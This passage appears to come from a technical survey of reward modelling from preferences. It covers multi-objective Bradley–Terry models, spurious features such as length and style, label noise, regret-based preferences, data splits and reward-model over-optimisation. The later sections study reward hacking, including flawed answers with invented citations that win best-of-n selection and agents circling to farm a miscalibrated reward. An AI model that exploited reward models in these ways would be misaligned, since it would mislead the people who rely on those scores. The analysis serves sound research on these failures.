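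#### How accurate the predictions are

For training, Zhou and Ong looked up the results of 600 designs, which can form 360,000 ordered pairs. In most random pairs the first design does not dominate the second, so they replaced many of these negative examples with positive ones, aiming for about half of each.

The ensemble was about 92% accurate on all three of the benchmark's image data sets. This figure overstates how well it did, because most test pairs are negative too. An untrained network scored between 12% and 16%, apparently by answering yes almost every time, so a network that always answered no would score about 85%.

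The F1 score is more informative here. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't count correct negative answers, so a model that always answers no scores 0. The ensemble scored 0.76 on CIFAR-10, one of the data sets, which means it made about 63 mistakes (missed cases plus false alarms) for every 100 cases of dominance it correctly identified.

#### What the search found

The search starts with 50 random designs. Over 2,000 generations it recombines and alters them, using the predicted dominance relations to decide which to keep. It measures real performance again only at the end. The table shows the error rate of the most accurate design it found.

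| Data set | SiamNAS | SiamNAS, predictor trained on CIFAR-10 | Random search | Best design in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.63% | 5.63% | 6.18% | 5.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.39% | 27.03% | 28.60% | 26.49% |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 54.07% | 53.63% | 54.64% | 52.69% |

SiamNAS found the best possible design for CIFAR-10. Several methods that optimise only accuracy did better on CIFAR-100, and one did better on ImageNet-16-120. The search took about 0.01 GPU days, or 14 minutes, excluding the time needed to measure up to 650 designs (about 4% of the benchmark). ReNAS, another method, measured only 90 designs and ran in a tenth of the time.

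Dominance prediction may not fully explain these results. When the search must choose among designs that do not dominate one another, it keeps those with the most parameters, because larger networks tend to be more accurate. Two of the three objectives, the numbers of parameters and operations, need no prediction because a program can count them exactly. An ordinary Siamese network could rank designs by accuracy, and the search could combine that ranking with the counts to determine dominance. Zhou and Ong do not test this simpler alternative.

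### A Bradley–Terry model with four outcomes

SiamNAS predicts which design dominates but gives no scores, so it cannot supply a reward for reinforcement learning. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose a model that learns one reward per objective from four kinds of label: better, worse, equal and incomparable. Each trajectory has a vector of utilities, one for each of *d* objectives, and *δ* is the difference between two such vectors. With *m* as the average of the *d* differences, the four outcomes get these scores:

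better: (*δ*₁ + … + *δ*_d) / 2

worse: −(*δ*₁ + … + *δ*_d) / 2

equal: *α*

incomparable: *γ*√((*δ*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*δ*_d − *m*)²) + *β*

The model converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The parameters *α* and *β* set how readily the expert calls a pair equal or incomparable, and *γ* sets the sensitivity to conflict. The square root measures how much the differences vary. Swapping the pair reverses the sign of the sum but leaves the squares unchanged, so the model has the required symmetry.

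With a single objective the square root is zero. If incomparability is then impossible, the formulas reduce to Davidson's model of ties.

With two objectives, *γ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0, differences of (3, 3) give scores of 3, −3, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 0.05, 1.65 and 1, so "better" has a probability of 20.09/22.78, or 88%. For (3, −3), the sum is 0 and the square root is √18, or 4.24. The exponentials are then 1, 1, 1.65 and 69.6, so "incomparable" has a probability of 95%.

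| Differences | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 88.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| (3, −3) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (3, 0) | 30.5% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 56.8% |

The last row is wrong because "incomparable" is the most likely outcome even though one item is faster and just as safe, and so dominates the other. The square root measures how unequal the differences are, not whether their signs conflict.

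Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, *γ* must be below 0.707 to make "better" more likely than "incomparable" whenever the first item dominates. At *γ* = 0.5, "better" has a probability of 48% in the last row, compared with 31% for "incomparable". In the second row, where the objectives conflict, "incomparable" still has a probability of 70%.

With three objectives, *γ* must lie between 0.306 and 0.612, but with four, no value works. If the differences are proportional to (1, 1, 1, −1), the objectives conflict. The sum contributes 1 to "better" and the square root is 1.73, so *γ* must exceed 0.577. If the differences are proportional to (1, 0, 0, 0), one option dominates. The sum then contributes 0.5 and the square root is 0.87, so *γ* must be below 0.577. The gap between the two requirements widens as objectives are added.

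### Why the loss cannot be convex

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score gap, meaning that its curve never bends downwards. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, any minimum that training finds is therefore as low as any other. The four-outcome model's loss is not convex. In the worked example, the loss for an "incomparable" label is 0.05 at (3, −3) and, because of the swap symmetry, also 0.05 at (−3, 3). Halfway between them, at (0, 0), it is 1.54, whereas a convex loss could be no higher than 0.05 there.

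A different formula would not help. Drago and colleagues ask only that "better" and "worse" be the most likely outcomes when all objectives strongly agree, "equal" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when strong differences conflict. No model with two or more objectives can meet these requirements and have a convex loss for every label. The proof follows the line of differences (*x*, −*x*) and assumes that all four losses are convex:

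1. "Incomparable" must be the most likely outcome at both ends of the line, because a swap turns one end into the other. Its probability there exceeds one quarter, so its loss levels off at both ends.
2. A convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same along the whole line. At the midpoint "equal" must be more likely, so this constant probability is below one half.
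3. The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would make it at least as high there as at the midpoint. But it has to be above the constant probability of "incomparable" at the midpoint and below it at the ends.
4. "Better" and "worse" then share more than half of the probability at each end. Neither can reach one half, because "incomparable" must be more likely than either. Both therefore stay above zero, and by the argument in step 2 both are constant.
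5. With the other three constant, "equal" is constant too, so it is zero everywhere. This contradicts the requirement that it be the most likely outcome at the midpoint.

For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Drago and colleagues also bound the gap between the learned and true probabilities of the four labels. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of comparisons. If training stops at another local minimum, the bound includes an extra term proportional to the share of incomparable pairs, and more data does not reduce this term.

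An "incomparable" label records that the objectives conflict, but not which item is better on which objective. With two objectives, a program can get around this by guessing the missing information for every such pair, which makes the remaining problem convex. For a fixed number of features, the number of consistent combinations of guesses grows only polynomially with the amount of data, so the program can try them all. Nobody has yet found an efficient equivalent for three objectives. Convexity matters less for deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights even under the plain Bradley–Terry model.

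### What the labels reveal about each objective

The four probabilities depend on the differences only through their sum and their spread (the square root in the formula). With two objectives, a sum of 4 and a spread of 1.41 imply differences of 3 and 1, but either could be the difference in speed, with the other in safety. Drago and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons are varied enough, matching the differences to the objectives for one pair fixes the match for all pairs. The labels therefore determine both rewards once someone has identified which is which.

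The labels also don't determine the scale of the conflict, because the model multiplies the spread by *γ*. Differences of (3, 1) with *γ* = 0.5 give the same probabilities as (2.5, 1.5) with *γ* = 1. The sum is 4 in both cases, so the labels do determine the total reward, up to the usual constant. The engineer has to choose *γ*, which sets how strongly the learned objectives disagree.

With three objectives, much more remains undetermined. The differences form a point in space, and the model uses only the point's position along the diagonal, where all three differences are equal, and its distance from that diagonal. Rotating every point around the diagonal changes neither. For example, a half turn moves (3, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 2). Both points have a sum of 3 and a spread of 2.45, so the model gives them the same probabilities under any parameters, even though one item dominates in the first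 case and the objectives conflict in the second. More comparisons of the same kind cannot determine which description is right.

Drago and colleagues note that other researchers avoid this ambiguity by telling the expert how to weigh the objectives, or by collecting separate feedback on each objective. Both methods take more effort from the expert than giving a single label per pair.

### Which policies survive the ambiguity

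A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When objectives conflict, there is usually no single best policy, so the aim is to find the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A common method is to give each objective a weight, add up the weighted rewards and train a policy on the total. Repeating this with different weights produces different policies on the front.

The policy for equal weights is always recoverable, because the labels determine the total reward. For other weights, whether the policy is recoverable depends on the number of objectives and the choice of *γ*.

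If there are two objectives and the engineer sets *γ* to 0.6 when its true value is 0.3, the learned objectives differ half as much as the real ones. Putting all the weight on one learned objective is the same as weighting the real ones 75% and 25%. Every policy found this way is still on the true front, but someone who cares only about speed cannot get the fastest policy.

Setting *γ* too low is worse than setting it too high. If *γ* is set to half its true value, putting all the weight on one learned objective is equivalent to weighting the real objectives at 150% and −50%, which rewards the car for being unsafe. The guarantees that Drago and colleagues prove therefore assume that the engineer sets *γ* to at least its true value.

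With three objectives, rotation can produce negative weights even when *γ* is exactly right. After half a turn, putting all the weight on the first learned objective is equivalent to weighting the true objectives by −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Policies trained with nearly equal weights are still on the true front. The guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal, and at the extremes another policy could be better on all three objectives at once by up to a quarter of the largest objective's range. There is no useful guarantee for more than three objectives.

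### Tests on a grid and on a student's choices

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that takes 20 steps in a five-by-five grid. One objective rewards reaching the bottom-right cell and another rewards staying near the top row, so time spent on one leaves less for the other. A simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories in each of ten runs.

With two objectives, the learned reward maps closely matched the true ones, apart from a constant. Adding a third objective, avoiding obstacles, mixed the maps. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two maps, and the map for the top row gained a reward in the bottom-right corner.

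This shows that the predicted ambiguities arise in practice, but the experiment was an easy test of the learning method. The expert's labels came from the same four-outcome model, and training used the true value of *γ*. The researchers also identified the learned maps by comparing them with the true rewards, which would not be available with a human expert. They leave tests with other environments, and with experts who do not follow the model, to future work.

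Related methods have learned from a real person. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) models someone who judges items by several hidden utilities and keeps every item in a set that no other item dominates. It estimates the number of utilities by comparing how well models with different numbers predict held-out choices, whereas Drago and colleagues assume the number is known.

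*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies a similar model with two utilities to 160 choices that a student made among images of 50 ellipses. The criteria were roundness and alignment with the horizontal and vertical axes. On choices left out of training, the model was 84% accurate at predicting whether the student would keep or reject an ellipse. It also found incomparable pairs, in which each ellipse was better on one of the learned utilities. The data did not show which utility stood for roundness and which for alignment, an ambiguity that also remains in the four-outcome model with two objectives.

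## Errors that come from the preference data

An antisymmetric network can still learn the wrong reward. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the network learns to give longer answers higher scores, and swapping the two answers still reverses its output. The swap test and the identical-items test cannot detect this error because it comes from the preference data.

### Features that go with winning

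A feature is spurious if winners tend to have more of it than losers, but that isn't why people prefer them. In the linear encoder described earlier, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the winner's value minus the loser's, so training increases the weight of any feature that winners tend to have more of. Real networks measure quality imperfectly, so a spurious feature that usually accompanies quality improves their predictions. A network that measured quality perfectly would gain nothing from it.

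An early systematic study of the problem was *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, in which Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. To generate trajectories, they replaced a varying share of an expert controller's actions with random ones, then used the true reward to label pairs of trajectories. They trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

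| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

All three learned rewards gave the less successful robot a higher total than the more successful one, so the fault was in the rewards, not the robots' training. In the feeding task, most training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) rise and fall together. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the person's head.

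Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was one that the true reward depends on. Leaving out a relevant input also caused failures. When the reward model had no input describing the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Its success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the model had all the relevant inputs.

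### Length and style in text

Some likely spurious features of text are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts an answer's characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and measures the share of its words that also appear in the question. Comparing such measurements between preferred and rejected answers before training shows which features a model could exploit.

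In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When only one answer had a structured format, such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with no other information about the answers would learn to add log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, for structure and 0.18 points for jargon.

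These shares don't prove that annotators liked the features, since structured answers may also have been better in other ways. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature. They tested length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs for each, and three people judged every pair. Reward models trained on the same data set disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, adding a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked what the model rewarded. Structure was an exception. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed, so removing this preference would not clearly improve the models.

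Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the wordy correct ones 477. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data, picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

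#### Correcting the bias

The simplest corrections change the training pairs or the loss. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does both. It samples pairs to balance length better, and it treats the reward as a quality score plus a constant times the answer's length, so that the quality score doesn't have to account for length. If the longer answer won 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, balancing them fully would require discarding 2,000 of those 6,000. Both methods assume that length has no value in itself, which may not be true of the legal documents the lawyers compared.

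Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature, such as jargon, always lost. Further training on these pairs reduced the model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in its RewardBench score. With too many of these pairs, a model will learn to penalise jargon even where a technical term is the right word.

Fein and colleagues correct a finished model without retraining it. They average the encodings of wordy answers, subtract the average for concise answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that stands for wordiness. For every new answer with encoding *h*, they then remove the part that lies along *p*:

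corrected *h* = *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p*

If the final layer computes the score as *w*·*h*, this subtracts (*w*·*p*)(*p*·*h*), the part of the score that came from wordiness. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward in the older model fell from 0.611 to 0.067, while average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method reduced a bias against expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". It did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the five reward models preferred the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

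A correction can also reduce a bias across all prompts together but leave one between answers to the same prompt, which are what a reward model usually compares. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a published method that removes the overall relationship between length and reward. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias instead of shifting the reward to a related feature.

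### Random errors in the labels

Suppose each label has a chance *ε* of being wrong, regardless of the pair. With unlimited data, the share of wins that the model sees for *a* is:

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*) sigmoid(true gap)

The learned gap is the one that gives this probability under the Bradley–Terry model.

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% wrong | Learned gap, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
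| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 |

Random errors preserve the order of the rewards as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but they shrink the gaps between rewards, especially the large ones. With 10% errors, no learned gap can exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Forced choices under Rao and Kupper's model have the opposite effect, shrinking small gaps by the largest share.

The compressed gaps also no longer add up. If *a* leads *b* by 3 points and *b* leads *c* by 3, the table gives learned gaps of 1.83 for each of these pairs but only 2.18 for *a* against *c*, so no set of scores fits all three. Building the error rate into the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

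Tien and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from four types of imperfect annotator: one who chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, one who gave less weight to early rewards, one who skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one who made 10% random mistakes. Robots trained on the resulting rewards did much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on test pairs stayed high. The annotator who skipped bad pairs gave no wrong labels, but skipping them left the reward model with fewer examples of bad behaviour to train on.

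### Systematic errors and mixed annotators

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data does not average them out. Take pairs of equally good answers, and suppose 10% of annotators always choose the longer one while the rest choose at random. The longer answer then wins 55% of the time, and the model learns to score it 0.20 points higher. With 100 pairs, chance alone could produce a gap that large even if everyone chose at random, because the standard error is 0.20. With 10,000 pairs the standard error falls to 0.02, but the biased annotators still produce a gap of 0.20.

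Annotators can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If 60% of them always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one, a reward model trained on the pooled data scores the short answer 0.41 points higher. It would learn the same difference if every annotator mildly preferred short answers. The model cannot distinguish these cases, and a system trained on its scores would give everyone short answers.

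A reward model trained on pooled comparisons does not always favor the answer that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer the short answer and choose it 55% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer the long one and choose the short one only 2% of the time. The short answer then wins 34% of comparisons, so the long one gets the higher score. Influence also depends on how many pairs each annotator labels, so a small group that labels half of the pairs has half of the influence.

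If the network also took the annotator's identity as an input, it could learn different scores for different people, much as the drafting networks scored the same card differently for different decks. But a developer training a single system for everyone would still have to decide how to combine those scores.

### Curating 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), shows how much label quality matters at a large scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public data sets, and kept 26 million after curation. The work had two stages:

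1. Over eight rounds, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more pairs with these checked examples as a guide. After each round, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those that the current reward model got wrong. This stage produced about one million pairs.
2. For the remaining millions, the researchers kept labels that agreed with their reward models and sent some of the conflicting pairs to language models for another judgement. No person took part in this stage.

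In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set, but adding curated pairs kept improving the results. With 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The quality of the human checking made a large difference. The table shows average benchmark scores after a single round.

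| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting set only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and answers | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs checked with notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs checked with notes, search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

In a separate comparison, checking by language models alone added only 0.1 points.

The researchers also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back into the training set, which raised the final model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would leave them random, so the gain suggests that most of these labels were wrong, at least by the standards of the benchmarks. But where the original annotators had different tastes, reversing the labels would replace their preferences with those of the people who did the checking.

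Curation may also work less well for matters of taste. Liu, Zeng and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which more data improved models of objective preferences, such as correctness, but not of subjective ones. Disagreement among annotators could explain this, since collecting more data does not reduce the disagreement.

### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

Accurate labels can still mislead if the loss assumes the wrong reason for people's choices. For trajectories, the usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards:

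P(*a* beats *b*) = sigmoid(sum of rewards in *a* − sum of rewards in *b*)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward that a perfect agent could still collect from situation *s*. If actions have predictable results, then:

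regret = *V*(start) − (sum of rewards + *V*(end))

P(*a* beats *b*) = sigmoid(regret of *b* − regret of *a*)

One example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. With illustrative numbers, the two models compare the clips as follows.

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
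|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0 | −1 |
| *V* at the start | 2 | 1 |
| *V* at the end | −3 | 2 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The summed-reward model gives the clip of the car heading for the wall a 73% chance of being preferred, because the crash comes after the clip ends and so isn't counted in the sum. The regret model gives the same clip a 1% chance.

When actions have uncertain results, regret depends on the decision and not on luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose 0.5 on average, and the safe action would be better. Someone who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so their labels cannot show which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action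 when the prize is 11, even in clips where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices better by teaching people the rules of a delivery game and asking them to compare short clips of a van moving around a grid. With 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Both models learned a reward that produced near-optimal driving when given enough data, but the regret model needed fewer labels. This evidence comes from one simple game whose rewards the participants had learned. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely when an annotator watches an unfamiliar task. The regret model is also harder to train, because *V* changes whenever the learned reward does.

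In a second paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward. A clip's regret is the sum of how far the action at each step falls short of the best one. The network therefore learns the negative of each action's shortfall, called the optimal advantage, and the program treats it as a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for all others.

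If the network learns it exactly, the mistake does no harm. An agent that always takes the best action gets a total of 0, and any other behaviour gets less, so the best policy stays the same. Learning can even be faster, because each step's reward already shows whether the action was right.

Small errors in the learned advantage can matter when it is used as a reward. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step's value, so the best actions might get 0.1 instead of 0. The agent could then collect 0.1 at every step by going round in circles. If the best actions got −0.1, it would gain by ending the task early. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared two methods: using the learned advantage as a reward and choosing the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the total reward around the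 best loop correctly predicted which method would do better.

Including clips that continue after the task ends, with the agent staying in a final state, reduces the problem. These clips give the network examples whose advantage should be 0, which helps to set the constant, though not exactly.

### Splitting by item or by prompt

Engineers usually estimate a reward model's accuracy on pairs held out of training. If they pick these pairs at random, the same items may appear in both the training and held-out pairs. For example, six trajectories, ranked A to F from best to worst, form 15 pairs. The table compares two ways of splitting them.

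| | Split by pair | Split by item |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | The other 12 | A–C, A–E, C–E |
| Test pairs | A–C, B–E, D–F | B–D, B–F, D–F |
| Unused pairs | None | 9 that mix the two groups |
| Test items also in training | All six | None |

With the split by pair, a model can pass the test by memorising one score per trajectory. The training pairs show that A beats B and B beats C, so the memorised scores also put A above C. The other two test pairs follow in the same way, and the model reaches 100% accuracy without learning what makes a trajectory good. With the split by item, it has no memorised scores for B, D and F, so it has to rely on their features. This split leaves nine pairs unused, which an engineer can avoid by dividing the items before anyone labels the pairs.

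For text, it is usually safest to split the data into training and test sets by prompt. Four answers to one prompt form six pairs, and all six should go into the same set, along with the pairs from any near-copies of the prompt. The split should also come before swap augmentation. Otherwise, the reversed copy of a test pair could end up in the training set with its label. To find out whether a model works for new annotators, an engineer needs to split by annotator as well.

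Tien and colleagues split their data by trajectory, so their 1,770 test pairs came from 60 trajectories that were not in the training set. The 52,326 training pairs are the number that 324 trajectories can form, so the training data was far less varied than the number of pairs suggests. Test accuracy was still high for learned rewards that failed in use, because the test trajectories came from the same process as the training ones and shared their spurious features. Splitting by trajectory prevents memorisation from raising the score, but detecting spurious features requires test pairs in which those features favour the worse trajectory.

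### Easy pairs

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, includes such pairs. In its easy pairs the better answer also has the more attractive style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the worse answer has the more attractive style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
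| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first model does worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so style often outweighs content in its scores. Its accuracy would be 80% on a test set with 80% easy pairs and 20% hard ones, but 51% if the proportions were reversed. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models are close to chance on the hard pairs.

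Large differences in quality also make pairs easier to rank. Tien and colleagues' trajectories ranged from expert to random behaviour, so many of their pairs probably had an obvious winner. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs of similar quality and pairs of very different quality would show whether a model can also make finer distinctions.

Wrong labels in the test set also limit a model's score. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that always picks the better response scores about 80%. A model that scores well above that on a large test set must be predicting some of the annotators' mistakes, which is possible only if the mistakes are systematic or the test labels have leaked into training.

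## Errors that appear when the learned reward is optimised

A reward model can be a bad target for optimisation even if it ranks most held-out pairs correctly and its predicted preference reverses exactly when the inputs are swapped. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, whereas optimisation searches for the items with the highest scores. Some of those items score highly because the model overestimates them. Others are so unlike the training items that no label constrained their scores. Over-optimisation means increasing the learned reward until true quality levels off or falls.

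*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that as a language model trains, its text moves further from the reward model's own training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate instead of interpolating. The feeding robot's learned reward showed the same weakness when it kept rising as the spoon passed behind the person's head.

### Picking the best of *n* answers

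The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-*n* selection, in which a program generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. Suppose the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model has no overall bias, and it orders 75% of random pairs correctly. But the answer with the highest score probably has a positive error, because a positive error raises an answer's score and makes it more likely to be selected.

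Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true quality to expect behind a given score. When quality and error both average zero, it is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so the chosen answer's true quality is on average half its score. In the last column of the table, one answer in 1,000 also contains a trick, such as an invented citation, that earns it a score of 10 although its true quality is −2.

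| *n* | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Its true quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

Without the flaw, the overestimate grows from 1.09 points at *n* = 10 to 2.72 at *n* = 10,000. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the expected overestimate is at most √(2*v* log *n*), apart from any constant error shared by all answers to a prompt. In the example, *v* is the variance of the errors. The bound requires large errors to be about as rare as in a normal distribution.

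Normal errors make the score too high, but true quality still rises with *n*. With the flaw, true quality rises at first and then collapses, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a flawed answer, which then gets the highest score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed answer, so accuracy on held-out pairs stays close to 75% and ordinary testing would hardly reveal the flaw.

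Antisymmetry removes none of these failures. The model in the example compares answers by subtracting their scores, so swapping the two answers only flips the sign of the difference, and the flawed answer scores higher than the good one in either order.

### The 2022 scaling study

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and collecting human judgements of them would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used the InstructGPT reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as a "gold standard" in place of human judges. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

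They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used both best-of-*n* and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

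best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods. The first term in each formula is the gain there would be if the proxy stayed equally reliable, and the second is the loss as the proxy becomes less reliable. For best-of-*n*, the net gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

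Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for values up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

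Every proxy gave each answer a single score, so all of this over-optimisation occurred in antisymmetric models. The gold model defined true quality, so the study leaves out a further source of error, which is that real annotators may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### What later studies have confirmed and revised

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, which do not use one, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these verdicts well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls, but not the exact shape of the curve.

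Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for something Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly, the effect of the amount of data. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Moving further from the starting policy helps while *K* is below log *M*. Beyond that point, only more data helps, and progress is slow because increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises √log *M* by only 41%.

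The logarithm arises for the same reason that growth is slow in the best-of-*n* table. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. If they give no information about any other answer, the best strategy is to pick the best of those 2*M*, and the highest of 2*M* draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log 2*M*).

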